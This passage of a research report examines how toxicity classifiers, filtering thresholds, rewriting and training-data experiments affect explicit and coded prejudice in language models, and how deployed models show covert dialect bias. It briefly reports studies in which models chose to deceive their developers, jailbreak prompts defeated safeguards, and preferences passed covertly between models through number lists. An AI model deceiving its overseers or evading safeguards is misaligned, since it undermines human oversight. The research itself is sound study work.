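Lowering the threshold helps with coded harm only if coded text scores higher than harmless text. In an invented corpus of 10,000 pages, 100 are openly hostile, 100 are hostile in code and 9,800 are harmless. The classifier recognises open hostility well but gives coded pages the same range of scores as harmless ones.

| Threshold | Openly hostile pages removed | Coded pages removed | Harmless pages removed |
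|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 1 | 98 |
| 0.4 | 85 | 5 | 490 |
| 0.1 | 98 | 30 | 2,940 |

At every threshold, the filter removes 98 harmless pages for each coded one. Deleting pages at random would do as well, because there are 98 times as many harmless pages as coded ones. Lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.1 removes 25 more coded pages and 2,450 more harmless ones.

The score doesn't help identify which of these pages are coded. Each page that isn't openly hostile has about a 1% chance of being harmful, whatever its score. Under the removal rule, a developer who set *K* above 98*R* would have to remove all of them, and one who set it lower should keep them all.

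Real classifiers are rarely this uninformative, though they can come close or do worse. Perspective gave sentences with dog whistles lower scores on average than the same sentences with ordinary group names. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of a related task, recognising incivility in tweets by members of Congress, in which Perspective's F1 did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. In both cases the remedy is a score based on better information, such as the surrounding conversation or knowledge of the code.

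### Dolma's two thresholds

*Dolma* (2024), which describes the corpus of the same name, tests two very different thresholds. It trains two small classifiers on comments from Jigsaw, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and uses them to remove individual sentences rather than whole pages.

| | Threshold | Content removed |
|---|---|---|
| "High" | 0.4 | 5.5–7.3% |
| "Low" | 0.0004 | 29.1–34.9% |

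If the scores were true probabilities, the removal rule would imply that keeping a harmful sentence is 1.5 times as bad as losing a harmless one at a threshold of 0.4, and about 2,500 times as bad at 0.0004.

The team chose the permissive threshold because it needed between 2 and 3 trillion tokens, not for those reasons. The stricter filter generally led to better results on tests of the trained model's abilities. But the filters for quality, toxicity and duplicates overlapped very little, so together they removed more text than expected. *R* was high because of this shortage of text. The team planned to start with more web pages next time and filter more strictly.

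Most scores were close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 would probably have changed little. However, roughly a quarter of the content scored between 0.0004 and 0.4. Much of it must have been text that the classifier rated as almost certainly harmless. That text could easily include coded hostility, mixed with a huge amount of ordinary writing.

### Grades in "Toxicity of the Commons"

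In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) had a stronger reason not to delete text. They worked with old books and newspapers, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries, for Common Corpus, a collection of openly usable training text. This material is far scarcer than web text, and much of it reflects the prejudices of its time.

They scored each text from 0 to 3 on five dimensions: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence.

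| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Mentions a stereotype or violence objectively, or not at all |
| 1 | Implies a prejudice or suggests violence without saying so |
| 2 | States a prejudice clearly but not very aggressively |
| 3 | Openly promotes hatred or superiority, or calls for violence |

A historian's account of a massacre should score 0 because it reports hatred without endorsing it. Arnett and colleagues also told annotators to disregard slurs, because they wanted to detect implied bias without overreacting to particular words. A word list would have done badly on this material. In one set of old newspapers, for example, "bitch" always referred to a dog or another animal.

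The scale mixes severity with explicitness. By its definitions, a veiled suggestion to massacre the villagers scores 1, while a plain statement that they are lazy scores 2. The score determines how a text is treated. A model rewrites the highest-scoring texts in a "detoxified" form, but texts with low scores stay in the corpus with a content warning, so the veiled call for a massacre would get only the warning.

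Separate scores for severity and explicitness would avoid this. Arnett and colleagues kept the scheme simple because they thought a language model would struggle to apply more than four levels. They used Llama 3.1 to label about 2 million texts after checking its answers against 15 passages labelled by people, a very small test. On every dimension except violence, generally fewer than 5% of texts scored above 0.

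They then trained Celadon, a much smaller classifier, to copy the labels, and used it to filter the corpus before release. According to *Common Corpus* (2025), Celadon scores 100,000 texts in 5 minutes, compared with 3.4 hours for the small version of Llama 3.1.

### A label for doubtful cases

Qwen3Guard, one of the guardrails in the June 2026 audit, labels texts as safe, unsafe or "controversial", the last for texts whose safety depends on context or policy. Stranisci and colleagues found that it labelled an advertisement for cannabis sweets controversial. That seems reasonable, since the sweets are legal in some places and not in others. But it also gave this label to the medical sentence about scraping a wart, under the heading of unethical acts, which looks like a plain mistake.

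For most of their comparisons, Stranisci and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe, so Qwen3Guard's high flagging rates for women and transgender people include doubtful cases. A training filter that did the same would lose the benefit of the middle label, which is useful only if it is treated differently from the other two.

### Choices between keeping and removing

A scale lets a developer respond in more ways than a yes-or-no filter does.

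| Response | What happens to the text | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | It stays unchanged | The model may learn the prejudice |
| Label | It gets a warning or a marker | The model may ignore the marker, or learn to produce such text on request |
| Down-weight | The model sees it less often | Harmless text in the same group also becomes rarer |
| Add context | A note explains the code or corrects the claim | Someone has to understand the code first |
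| Rewrite | A model produces a milder version | The record of what people wrote disappears |
| Remove | It leaves the corpus | Harmless text goes too |

Several of these are already in use. Arnett and colleagues report that Google used Perspective to add markers to part of the training data for its PaLM 2 model. The Dolma team's software can delete text, replace it or sample it less often. If a document contained five or fewer pieces of personal information, such as email addresses, the team replaced them. If it contained more, the team removed the document.

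If texts can be labelled as well as kept or removed, there are two thresholds instead of one. Suppose *R* is 1 and *K* is 4, and that a label halves the harm of a harmful text but adds a loss of 0.1. The expected loss is then 4*p* for keeping a text, 2*p* + 0.1 for labelling it, and 1 − *p* for removing it. Keeping texts below *p* = 0.05, labelling those between 0.05 and 0.3, and removing the rest gives the lowest expected loss. Without labels, the only threshold would be 0.2. The halving is an assumption, and only training experiments, such as those in the Safety Pretraining project, can test what labels and rewriting do to a model.

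Down-weighting a text is hard to justify if harm grows in proportion to exposure. Suppose the text has probability *p* of being harmful, keeping a harmful text does damage *K*, and removing a harmless one loses value *R*. If the text gets a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the expected loss is *wpK* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *p*)*R*. This is linear in *w*, so the loss is nearly always lowest when the text is kept fully or removed. A weight in between makes sense if harm grows faster than exposure, for example if ten hostile pages do more than ten times the damage of one.

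In theory, adding context is the best way to handle coded harm. A note beside Hawley's speech could explain how antisemites have used "cosmopolitan" and leave the speech intact for readers who take it literally. But the note could also accuse a speaker of antisemitism he never intended. Adding a note, like labeling, down-weighting or rewriting the text, also requires a filter that can detect the code.

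### The case for a single line

Some developers will still prefer one threshold and one response, with good reason. A single rule is easy to apply and check, as the audit of C4's word list showed. *Toxicity of the Commons* uses five dimensions, each with three boundaries between scores, so annotators can disagree in fifteen places instead of one.

A finely graded scale can also be more precise than its raters' judgments. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the questions about violence and genocide originally had five answers, but people didn't use them all consistently, so researchers reduced them to two. Sachdeva and Boudol found the same problem with language models. The models agreed well with one another about violence, but their use of the five answers didn't form a sensible order.

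However, choosing a single threshold still involves judging how bad each kind of error is, even if nobody states that judgement. The threshold's effect can also change when the scoring model changes, as happened when Perspective was retrained. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often used thresholds such as 0.7 without reporting or justifying them, so even simple rules can be hard to audit.

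A corpus developer can score harm on a scale and still set a clear threshold for removal. Hada and colleagues point out that continuous scores let different users choose different thresholds. The developer could remove open calls for violence under one published rule, keep everything else, and release the scores with the exact version of the classifier. Other people could then apply a stricter threshold, or count how much text it would remove, without scoring billions of pages again.

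## Training experiments: what removing or keeping harmful text does to a model

The choice of removal threshold depends partly on how much damage a harmful text does if it stays in the corpus. Researchers can measure this damage by training the same model on different versions of a corpus and comparing the results. Such experiments are expensive, so nearly all use models much smaller than those behind current chatbots, and most measure explicit harm.

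### Early filtering experiments

In 2021, Welbl and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, and identical models on the three versions of C4 that they had filtered with Perspective. Each model wrote 25 continuations for each of 100,000 snippets of web text, and also wrote text with no prompt. The table shows how often at least one of 25 outputs scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

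| Training text | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| Threshold 0.2 (85% of documents kept) | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| Threshold 0.1 (57% kept) | 56% | 20% | 11% |
| Threshold 0.05 (22% kept) | 41% | 17% | 4% |

The mildest filter removed 15% of the documents and lowered the rate after toxic prompts by 24 points. Removing another 63% lowered it by only 22 more. A simpler method using the unfiltered model lowered the rate to 31%, which was better than any of the filters. The model generated up to four versions of each continuation, and a separate classifier picked the least toxic.

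Human raters agreed that filtering made the models less toxic. But when Perspective still scored text as very toxic after strict filtering, the raters usually judged it harmless. About 30% of the strictest model's flagged continuations contained the word "gay", so some of the remaining high scores probably came from bias in Perspective.

Filtering also made the models worse at predicting text. The usual measure is loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With the strictest filter, loss rose by 0.17 on the documents Perspective scored as least toxic and by 0.9 on the most toxic, which means the model's typical probability for the correct token fell by about 16% and 59%, respectively. The F1 of a toxicity classifier built on the model's internal representations also fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.73.

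Filtering worsened the model's predictions more on text about or by some groups than others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors equally well, but filtering raised the loss more for actresses. It also raised the loss more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans. The loss rose more for tweets in African American English, which the unfiltered model already predicted poorly, than for tweets in White-aligned English. The over-removal that audits found in corpora therefore also affects models trained on the filtered text.

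Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, ran a larger comparison with 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters. They filtered C4 at five Perspective thresholds and also tried the reverse, removing the lowest-scoring documents. Before each test, every model got the same fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples).

| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Change in question-answering score |
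|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Score below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% |

Heavy filtering produced the least toxic output but also the worst recognition of toxicity. The model trained without the least toxic documents did best on every recognition test, including one on ToxiGen's largely implicit statements. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the poorer results may simply reflect a smaller corpus, but that doesn't explain why removing the least toxic 8% of documents helped while removing the most toxic 5% slightly hurt.

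The quality filters made models better at recognising toxicity but also more likely to produce it. In a separate test on the Pile, a corpus with 22 sources, removing all the books lowered toxic output by 6.2% and recognition by 1.3%. Models apparently learn to write abuse and to recognise it from much of the same text, so heavily filtering a corpus may make the resulting model worse at detecting abuse.

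### Adding 4chan to the training text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and argued for adding toxic text. Their argument starts from the way a model stores concepts, as directions in a space with many dimensions. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. They call this entanglement and measure it for each concept *i* by its largest overlap with any other concept *j*:

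entanglement of *i* = largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|

Each *v* is a direction of length 1, so the result runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same line). Suppose a model has to fit insults, football and cooking into two dimensions. If it spaces them evenly, each has an entanglement of 0.5. But if its training text contains few insults, it may store them along almost the same line as football, and then suppressing insults will also damage what it writes about football.

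A toy model with four dimensions and 12 patterns to learn behaved this way. The patterns that were rare in its training data were the most entangled, and their entanglement dropped sharply as they became more common. Li and colleagues then tried the idea on Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters:

1. They trained it on about 20 billion tokens of C4. They then trained further models on the same C4 text plus posts from 4chan, raising the proportion of 4chan in steps of five points up to 25%.
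2. They tested how well simple classifiers could recognise toxic statements from the activity inside each model. With 25% 4chan, these classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average, and a few parts of the model became especially good at separating toxic statements from harmless ones.
3. They steered the models. As a model wrote, they shifted the activity of 30 of its most informative parts away from toxicity.
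4. They scored the output with Perspective, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The table compares the C4 model with the one trained on 10% 4chan, which had the lowest toxicity after steering.

| | ToxiGen: C4 only | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: C4 only | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
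| Instruction not to be toxic | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The 4chan posts made the untreated model more toxic and the steered model less toxic. But medium and strong steering also did more damage to the 4chan model's general writing, as its higher loss shows, so it is fairer to compare treatments that lead to about the same loss. Medium steering of the 4chan model (a loss of 2.85) is close to strong steering of the C4 model (2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model no longer has an advantage on RealToxicityPrompts, where it scores 14.3 and the C4 model 13.3, but it is still much less toxic on ToxiGen, where it scores 8.2 and the C4 model 19.8.

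The benefit also depended on the kind of post-training. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, 10% 4chan text lowered the ToxiGen score from 38.9 to 27.5. With ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, the score fell only from 39.3 to 37.6. Prompts designed to defeat the safeguards succeeded on 46% of 200 requests to the strongly steered C4 model and 38.5% of requests to the strongly steered 4chan model. This difference of 15 requests could be due to chance.

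These results are weak evidence about coded harm. Posts on 4chan are mostly openly abusive, and the model was tiny by current standards. Perspective also scored the output, so a steered model that switched from slurs to insinuation would have looked like a success. Some of the posts may have contained codes such as the Operation Google names, but Li and colleagues didn't analyse them separately. Polished insinuation might be too rare and varied for a small model to learn as one concept.

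### Labels, rewriting and added context

In their Safety Pretraining project, Maini and colleagues (2025) scored web text for safety, then rewrote unsafe material or added context to it so that the model would still learn about the subject. Like Li and colleagues, they suspect that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

Filtering alone was also unreliable in that project. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that models trained on filtered text and then given safety training were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered text. In further attacks on the project's models, the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. Prompts containing several examples of bad behaviour also defeated the filtered models.

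Li and colleagues also tested two labelling methods from earlier work. One attaches a Perspective score to each training text, and the other adds a sentence stating whether the text is toxic. After training, a prompt with a "non-toxic" label should produce less toxic text. The two methods cut the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0, but the RealToxicityPrompts score only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1.

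Toxicity labels could backfire with coded harm. Perspective tends to give coded insults low scores, so they would carry a non-toxic label in the training text. A model asked for non-toxic text might then produce similar insults.

### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering has worked much better on dangerous science than on toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues wanted models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons, so they removed the 8.4% of pretraining documents that contained several terms from a specialised blocklist. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did poorly on the removed subject and as well as unfiltered models on others. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, although they could use the missing information when it was in the prompt.

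O'Brien and colleagues offer a speculative explanation for the difference. Precise knowledge, such as how a particular virus spreads, appears in a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. A tendency, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests, requires no precise knowledge, and a model can learn it almost anywhere in its training text.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens from training text instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Yet they could easily teach it to refuse medical questions, and it refused about twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same training.

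That seems to contradict the finding that filtering weakens recognition of toxicity. Rathi and Radford think the results differ because a model with no medical training can notice that a question is full of unfamiliar terms, whereas a model trained without toxic text has still seen the same words in harmless contexts. In support, they found that filtered models could tell medical text from other text but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, since the two were equally unfamiliar.

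Dog whistles are an extreme example of harmful language that uses familiar words. No filter could make "soy", "cosmopolitan" or "inner city" unfamiliar to a model without removing a lot of ordinary writing.

Coded prejudice seems to combine knowledge and tendency. Understanding a code requires precise knowledge. A reader who doesn't know about the 1904 massacre can't understand "That village needs another 1904." Removing every page that connects the date with the massacre, including histories and memorials, should keep a model from learning the code, but the model could then no longer recognise the threat. Removing only the hostile uses would leave the explanations in place, and GPT-3 may have learned the codes it knew from such explanations.

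The prejudice behind the code is more like a tendency. A model could learn to associate the villagers with theft from jokes, crime reports and thousands of remarks about umbrellas, and apply that association without knowing any code. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, removing coded text might keep a model from understanding codes but leave most of its prejudice.

However, filtering can shift some tendencies. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied how much text about AI was in the training data of their models, which again had 6.9 billion parameters. They gave each model thousands of scenarios in which an AI assistant could act acceptably or do something harmful, such as deceiving its developers. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action before any post-training.

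| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples did far more than filtering, though the extra stories made up about 1% of the training text. The good examples also helped on the textbook questions, for which Tice and colleagues had written no matching stories. The effect lasted through post-training. When prompted to behave well, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on extra bad examples also behaved better than the unfiltered model after post-training, much as Li and colleagues would predict.

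These were multiple-choice questions about AI, so they don't show that the same approach would reduce prejudice against people. Their filter also flagged 9.3% of pretraining documents and removed most discussion of the subject, good or bad. For the village, that would mean removing nearly everything written about it. If the result does carry over to prejudice against people, adding varied, accurate pages about the villagers might help more than trying to find every insinuation, and it wouldn't require a detector.

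### When harmless-looking text changes a model

Some experiments show that text can influence a model trained on it even when no reader would find anything wrong with the text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called one such effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that isn't purely numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then says "cat" more often than before.

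*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that the teacher and student start from the same base model. The lists have no hidden meaning that a person could learn to read. A likely explanation is that the teacher's preference slightly changes which digits the teacher generates, and that training on them pushes a closely related model towards the same preference.

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues reproduced it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power because it trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. In one test, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but only to 12.9% when they left out the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters. They could not check this for the OpenAI models in the original study because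 OpenAI does not publish its fine-tuning method. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports more reliable transfer, even of specific phrases, when researchers alter the teacher's internal activity instead of giving it an instruction.

Work from 2025 on "weird generalization" concerns facts that are harmless individually. For instance, a favourite composer, a birthplace and a diet might together identify one notorious person. A model fine-tuned on such facts could start answering other questions as that person would. A filter that checked each fact separately would find nothing harmful to remove.

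Neither line of research involved dog whistles. People share a dog whistle's meaning, so it doesn't depend on a related teacher model. Both effects also come from fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples, whereas coded text is a tiny part of a huge and varied pretraining corpus. Subliminal learning might matter more when developers use a model to rewrite training text for another model built from the same base, since the rewritten text could carry some of the first model's preferences.

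Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread. They trained models to behave in a certain way, for example unsafely, in one subject area and checked how often the behaviour appeared in others. The two rates followed roughly the same relationship across Qwen and Llama models of different sizes:

Φ⁻¹(rate in other areas) ≈ *a* + *b* × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained area)

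Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches out differences between rates close to 0% or 100%, and *a* and *b* are constants. Training more gently reduced the spread mainly because the models also learned less of the intended behaviour. Training only the later layers worked better for unsafe behaviour, because the models still learned it in the trained area but showed less of it elsewhere.

One explanation, discussed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), is that a model learns to imitate the kind of character who would have written the training examples. This resembles Henderson and McCready's idea that a dog whistle signals a persona. If both are right, a model trained on enough coded text might pick up the writer's other attitudes along with the code. This is a guess, but it is a reason to test models on subjects where the code never appears.

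### Finding harmful text by its influence

All the filters so far judge a text by its content. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, instead estimate what a text does to the model. They use influence functions, which approximate how the probability of a particular output would change if a training text *x* counted slightly more:

influence of *x* = −∇ log *p*(output) · *H*⁻¹ · ∇ loss(*x*)

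The gradient, ∇, shows how a quantity changes as each of the model's parameters changes. The formula therefore measures whether learning *x* would move the parameters in a direction that makes the output more likely. *H* corrects for the loss being much more sensitive to some parameter changes than to others.

The obvious way to use these scores did not work well. When Coalson and colleagues removed the half of the documents with the highest influence on toxic output and retrained a small model, toxicity fell by only a third and the model became much worse at predicting text. High-scoring documents were full of harmless tokens, such as "the" and punctuation marks. They therefore changed the method:

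1. They collected examples of toxic and harmless output.
2. They scored every token in the training text by its influence on the toxic examples minus its influence on the harmless ones.
3. They marked high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, starting with documents that contained many of them. They stopped at 2% of all tokens.
4. They trained a new model to predict the unmarked tokens as usual and penalised it for predicting the marked ones.

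The harmful text stays in the training data, but the model learns not to produce it. The table gives results for a model with a billion parameters. Each figure is the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations, averaged over many prompts. Different classifiers scored explicit and implicit toxicity, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Explicit toxicity | Implicit toxicity |
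|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.548 |
| Removing documents with listed words | 0.458 | 0.450 |
| Removing documents with a toxicity classifier | 0.375 | 0.404 |
| DPO | 0.437 | 0.401 |
| Steering each word with a second model | 0.162 | 0.286 |
| IF-GUIDE | 0.118 | 0.245 |

IF-GUIDE cut explicit toxicity by 80% and implicit toxicity by 55%, more than any other method. Even the word list reduced implicit toxicity by 18%, probably because pages with slurs often contain stereotypes too. These results are the best evidence so far that changing the training text can reduce implied harm in what a model writes.

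This evidence is still indirect, because a classifier trained mostly on explicit abuse chose the toxic examples. IF-GUIDE therefore targeted text that leads to open toxicity, and the drop in implicit toxicity was a side effect. The classifier for implicit toxicity may also have flagged some open insults. The model also became less fluent, and its perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) rose from 18.7 to 22.2.

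A developer could look for coded harm by starting from outputs that blame the villagers for missing umbrellas. The method might then find the remarks from which the model learned this accusation, even though no word in them is offensive. The developer would need examples of the prejudice but not a list of the codes. Coalson and colleagues didn't try this.

Computing time is less of an obstacle than one might expect. A small model scored a billion tokens in 7.5 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. At that speed, scoring the roughly 3 trillion tokens that the Dolma team wanted would take about 22,500 chip-hours. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 chip-hours for each training run.

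### Rewriting toxic text

Rewriting could in theory remove the harm and keep the information. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, had a language model paraphrase hateful statements while a second, deliberately toxic model indicated which words to avoid. They produced several versions of each statement and kept the one with the highest score:

score = 0.5 × (1 − toxicity) + 0.5 × similarity to the original

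Shao and colleagues then fine-tuned existing models on the rewritten text. For GPT2-XL, an older model, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 54% to 18%. It also fell from 40% to 19% for prompts about disability, a subject they had left out of the rewritten text. For LLaMA2-7B, the share fell from 59% to 16%, but the model's writing became much less varied and its perplexity rose from 7.5 to 18.4. They did not pretrain a model on rewritten text, so the effect of rewriting a whole corpus is unknown.

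They acknowledge that rewriting can lose sarcasm and emotional tone. With coded harm, the greater risk is that the rewriting preserves the harmful part. Here is how the formula could rank two versions of the umbrella sentence, with invented values for toxicity and similarity:

| Version | Toxicity | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Umbrellas tend to go missing when people from that village visit." | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.965 |
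| "Umbrellas sometimes go missing here." | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.845 |

The formula favors the version that keeps the accusation, because the toxicity classifier rates it as almost harmless. An open insult such as "People from that village are thieving idiots" could likewise become "People from that village can be careless about other people's property." The corpus would then contain fewer insults and more insinuations. Shao and colleagues warn that people could misuse such methods to write harmful text that looks safe.

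### How to test coded harm on its own

None of these experiments removed coded harm while leaving explicit harm in place. Most selected text by a toxicity score or by subject, so they can't show how much the coded part matters. A suitable experiment would train otherwise identical models on five versions of a corpus:

| Version | Openly hostile text | Coded hostile text | Harmless text on the same subjects |
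|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| No coded harm | Kept | Removed | Kept |
| No explicit harm | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Neither | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| Control | Kept | Kept | Some removed at random |

The control would lose as much text as the version without coded harm. In every version, neutral pages of the same length would replace any removed text, so that no model would do worse merely because it was trained on less text. Another version could keep the coded text and add notes explaining it.

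Labelling real codes is difficult, so researchers could start with an invented group and an invented code, and insert both into the corpus themselves. They would then know which pages were coded, and the model could not have learned the prejudice elsewhere. Real prejudices, however, have built up over centuries in all kinds of writing, so a second experiment would have to use them, with labels from people who know the codes.

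The tests should separately measure whether the model recognises the code when someone else uses it, whether it uses the code itself, and whether it treats the group worse when no code appears, for example when it has to guess who stole something. A single toxicity score mixes these together. If removing coded text made a model worse at recognising the code but no fairer in its guesses, the filter would have removed knowledge without reducing the prejudice. Researchers should run the tests before and after post-training, which can change a model's outputs without removing what it has learned.

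Coded text is also rare. Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated that about 1 in 2,000 documents in Dolma were extremist or hateful, and removing so little might have no visible effect on a small model. The experiment should therefore also test higher levels of coded text, such as the 1% that Tice and colleagues added or the 10% that Li and colleagues used. Each of Li and colleagues' training runs took at most 12 hours on 16 H100 chips, or 192 chip-hours. Training five versions at each of three levels, with three runs of each, would take about 8,600 chip-hours, less than half of what Tice and colleagues used for one run.

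A model that small might not understand insinuation. Removing the umbrella sentences would then change nothing, and the result would be weak evidence about larger models that do understand them. Researchers would first have to check that the model trained on the full corpus can explain what such a sentence implies, and use a larger model if it can't.

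## Observation of deployed models: coded prejudice in what they say

The chatbots that people use are much larger than the models in these experiments, and most developers don't publish the training text, so outsiders can usually study only the output. They can still test whether a model treats a group worse even when the prompt doesn't name the group.

### The same sentence in two dialects

The best-known test is in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). It adapts a sociolinguistic technique in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Here, a language model judged the writers of 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into Standardized American English, and no prompt mentioned race. One tweet starts "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and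 its translation starts "I am so happy".

They put each text into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. For an adjective *x*, the association with African American English is:

association = average of log [ p(*x* | African American English) / p(*x* | Standardized American English) ]

If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the original tweet and 1% after the translation, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69.

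Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-4's strongest associations with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans instead, they were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The researchers call prejudice in response to the dialect covert, and prejudice in response to the group's name overt.

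The researchers compared the results with surveys, beginning in 1933, in which Americans chose adjectives for ethnic groups. The models' covert associations were closest to the 1933 answers and more negative than those in any of the surveys. But the surveys asked people openly about a group, while the dialect test was indirect, so Americans today might also show more prejudice on an indirect test.

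The models also made hypothetical decisions. In the two trials, a text by the defendant was the only evidence.

| Decision | African American English | Standardized American English |
|---|---|---|
| Convict someone of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentence a murderer to death rather than life | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The jobs that the models associated least with African American English, such as professor and economist, mostly require a degree. The jobs they associated most with it included cook, soldier and guard. The strength of the association accounted for about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige.

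Every model tested leaned towards convicting speakers of African American English, although the percentages include old models such as GPT-2 and no court decides cases this way. Further tests with Appalachian English and garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

The models behaved rather like the prejudiced readers in the "inner city" experiment, who reacted to a racial cue in a text that never mentioned race. The tweets are not dog whistles, though, because their writers weren't sending a hidden message.

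### What human feedback changed

Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, whose post-training used people's judgements of its answers. The adjectives and scores below come from an earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). Favourability is scored from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
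|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| Favourability | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt uses African American English | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| Favourability | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Human feedback greatly improved the overt associations but made no significant difference to the covert ones, so the gap between them widened. This comparison involves only one pair of models, but the gap also widened with model size, as larger models showed less overt prejudice and more covert prejudice.

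Hofmann and colleagues think developers remove open racism because they recognise it. They note that common datasets for human feedback contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

### Tests on newer models

The covert prejudice has persisted in newer models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He wrote 35 short texts in both dialects and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them.

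| Question | Change in "yes" answers for African American English | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Would you hire this person? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker intelligent? | −18 points | 16 of 19 |
| Does the text express anger? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

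The first two gaps are the largest, but a model's judgment that a text doesn't sound professional might reflect what employers expect. Different answers about intelligence or anger are more worrying because they are harder to defend when the content is the same. Törnberg's texts were few and deliberately full of dialect features, so the gaps may be smaller for ordinary writing.

The toxicity result matters for filtering because a developer who used these models to label training text could remove too much African American English, as happened with C4.

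Törnberg also varied the names in short biographies. All 19 models favoured people with Black or Arab names over people with white names in hiring, yet 18 of them rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. He suggests that developers have overcorrected for the kind of discrimination that auditors most often test for. Someone who checked only how names affected hiring would conclude that the models favoured minorities.

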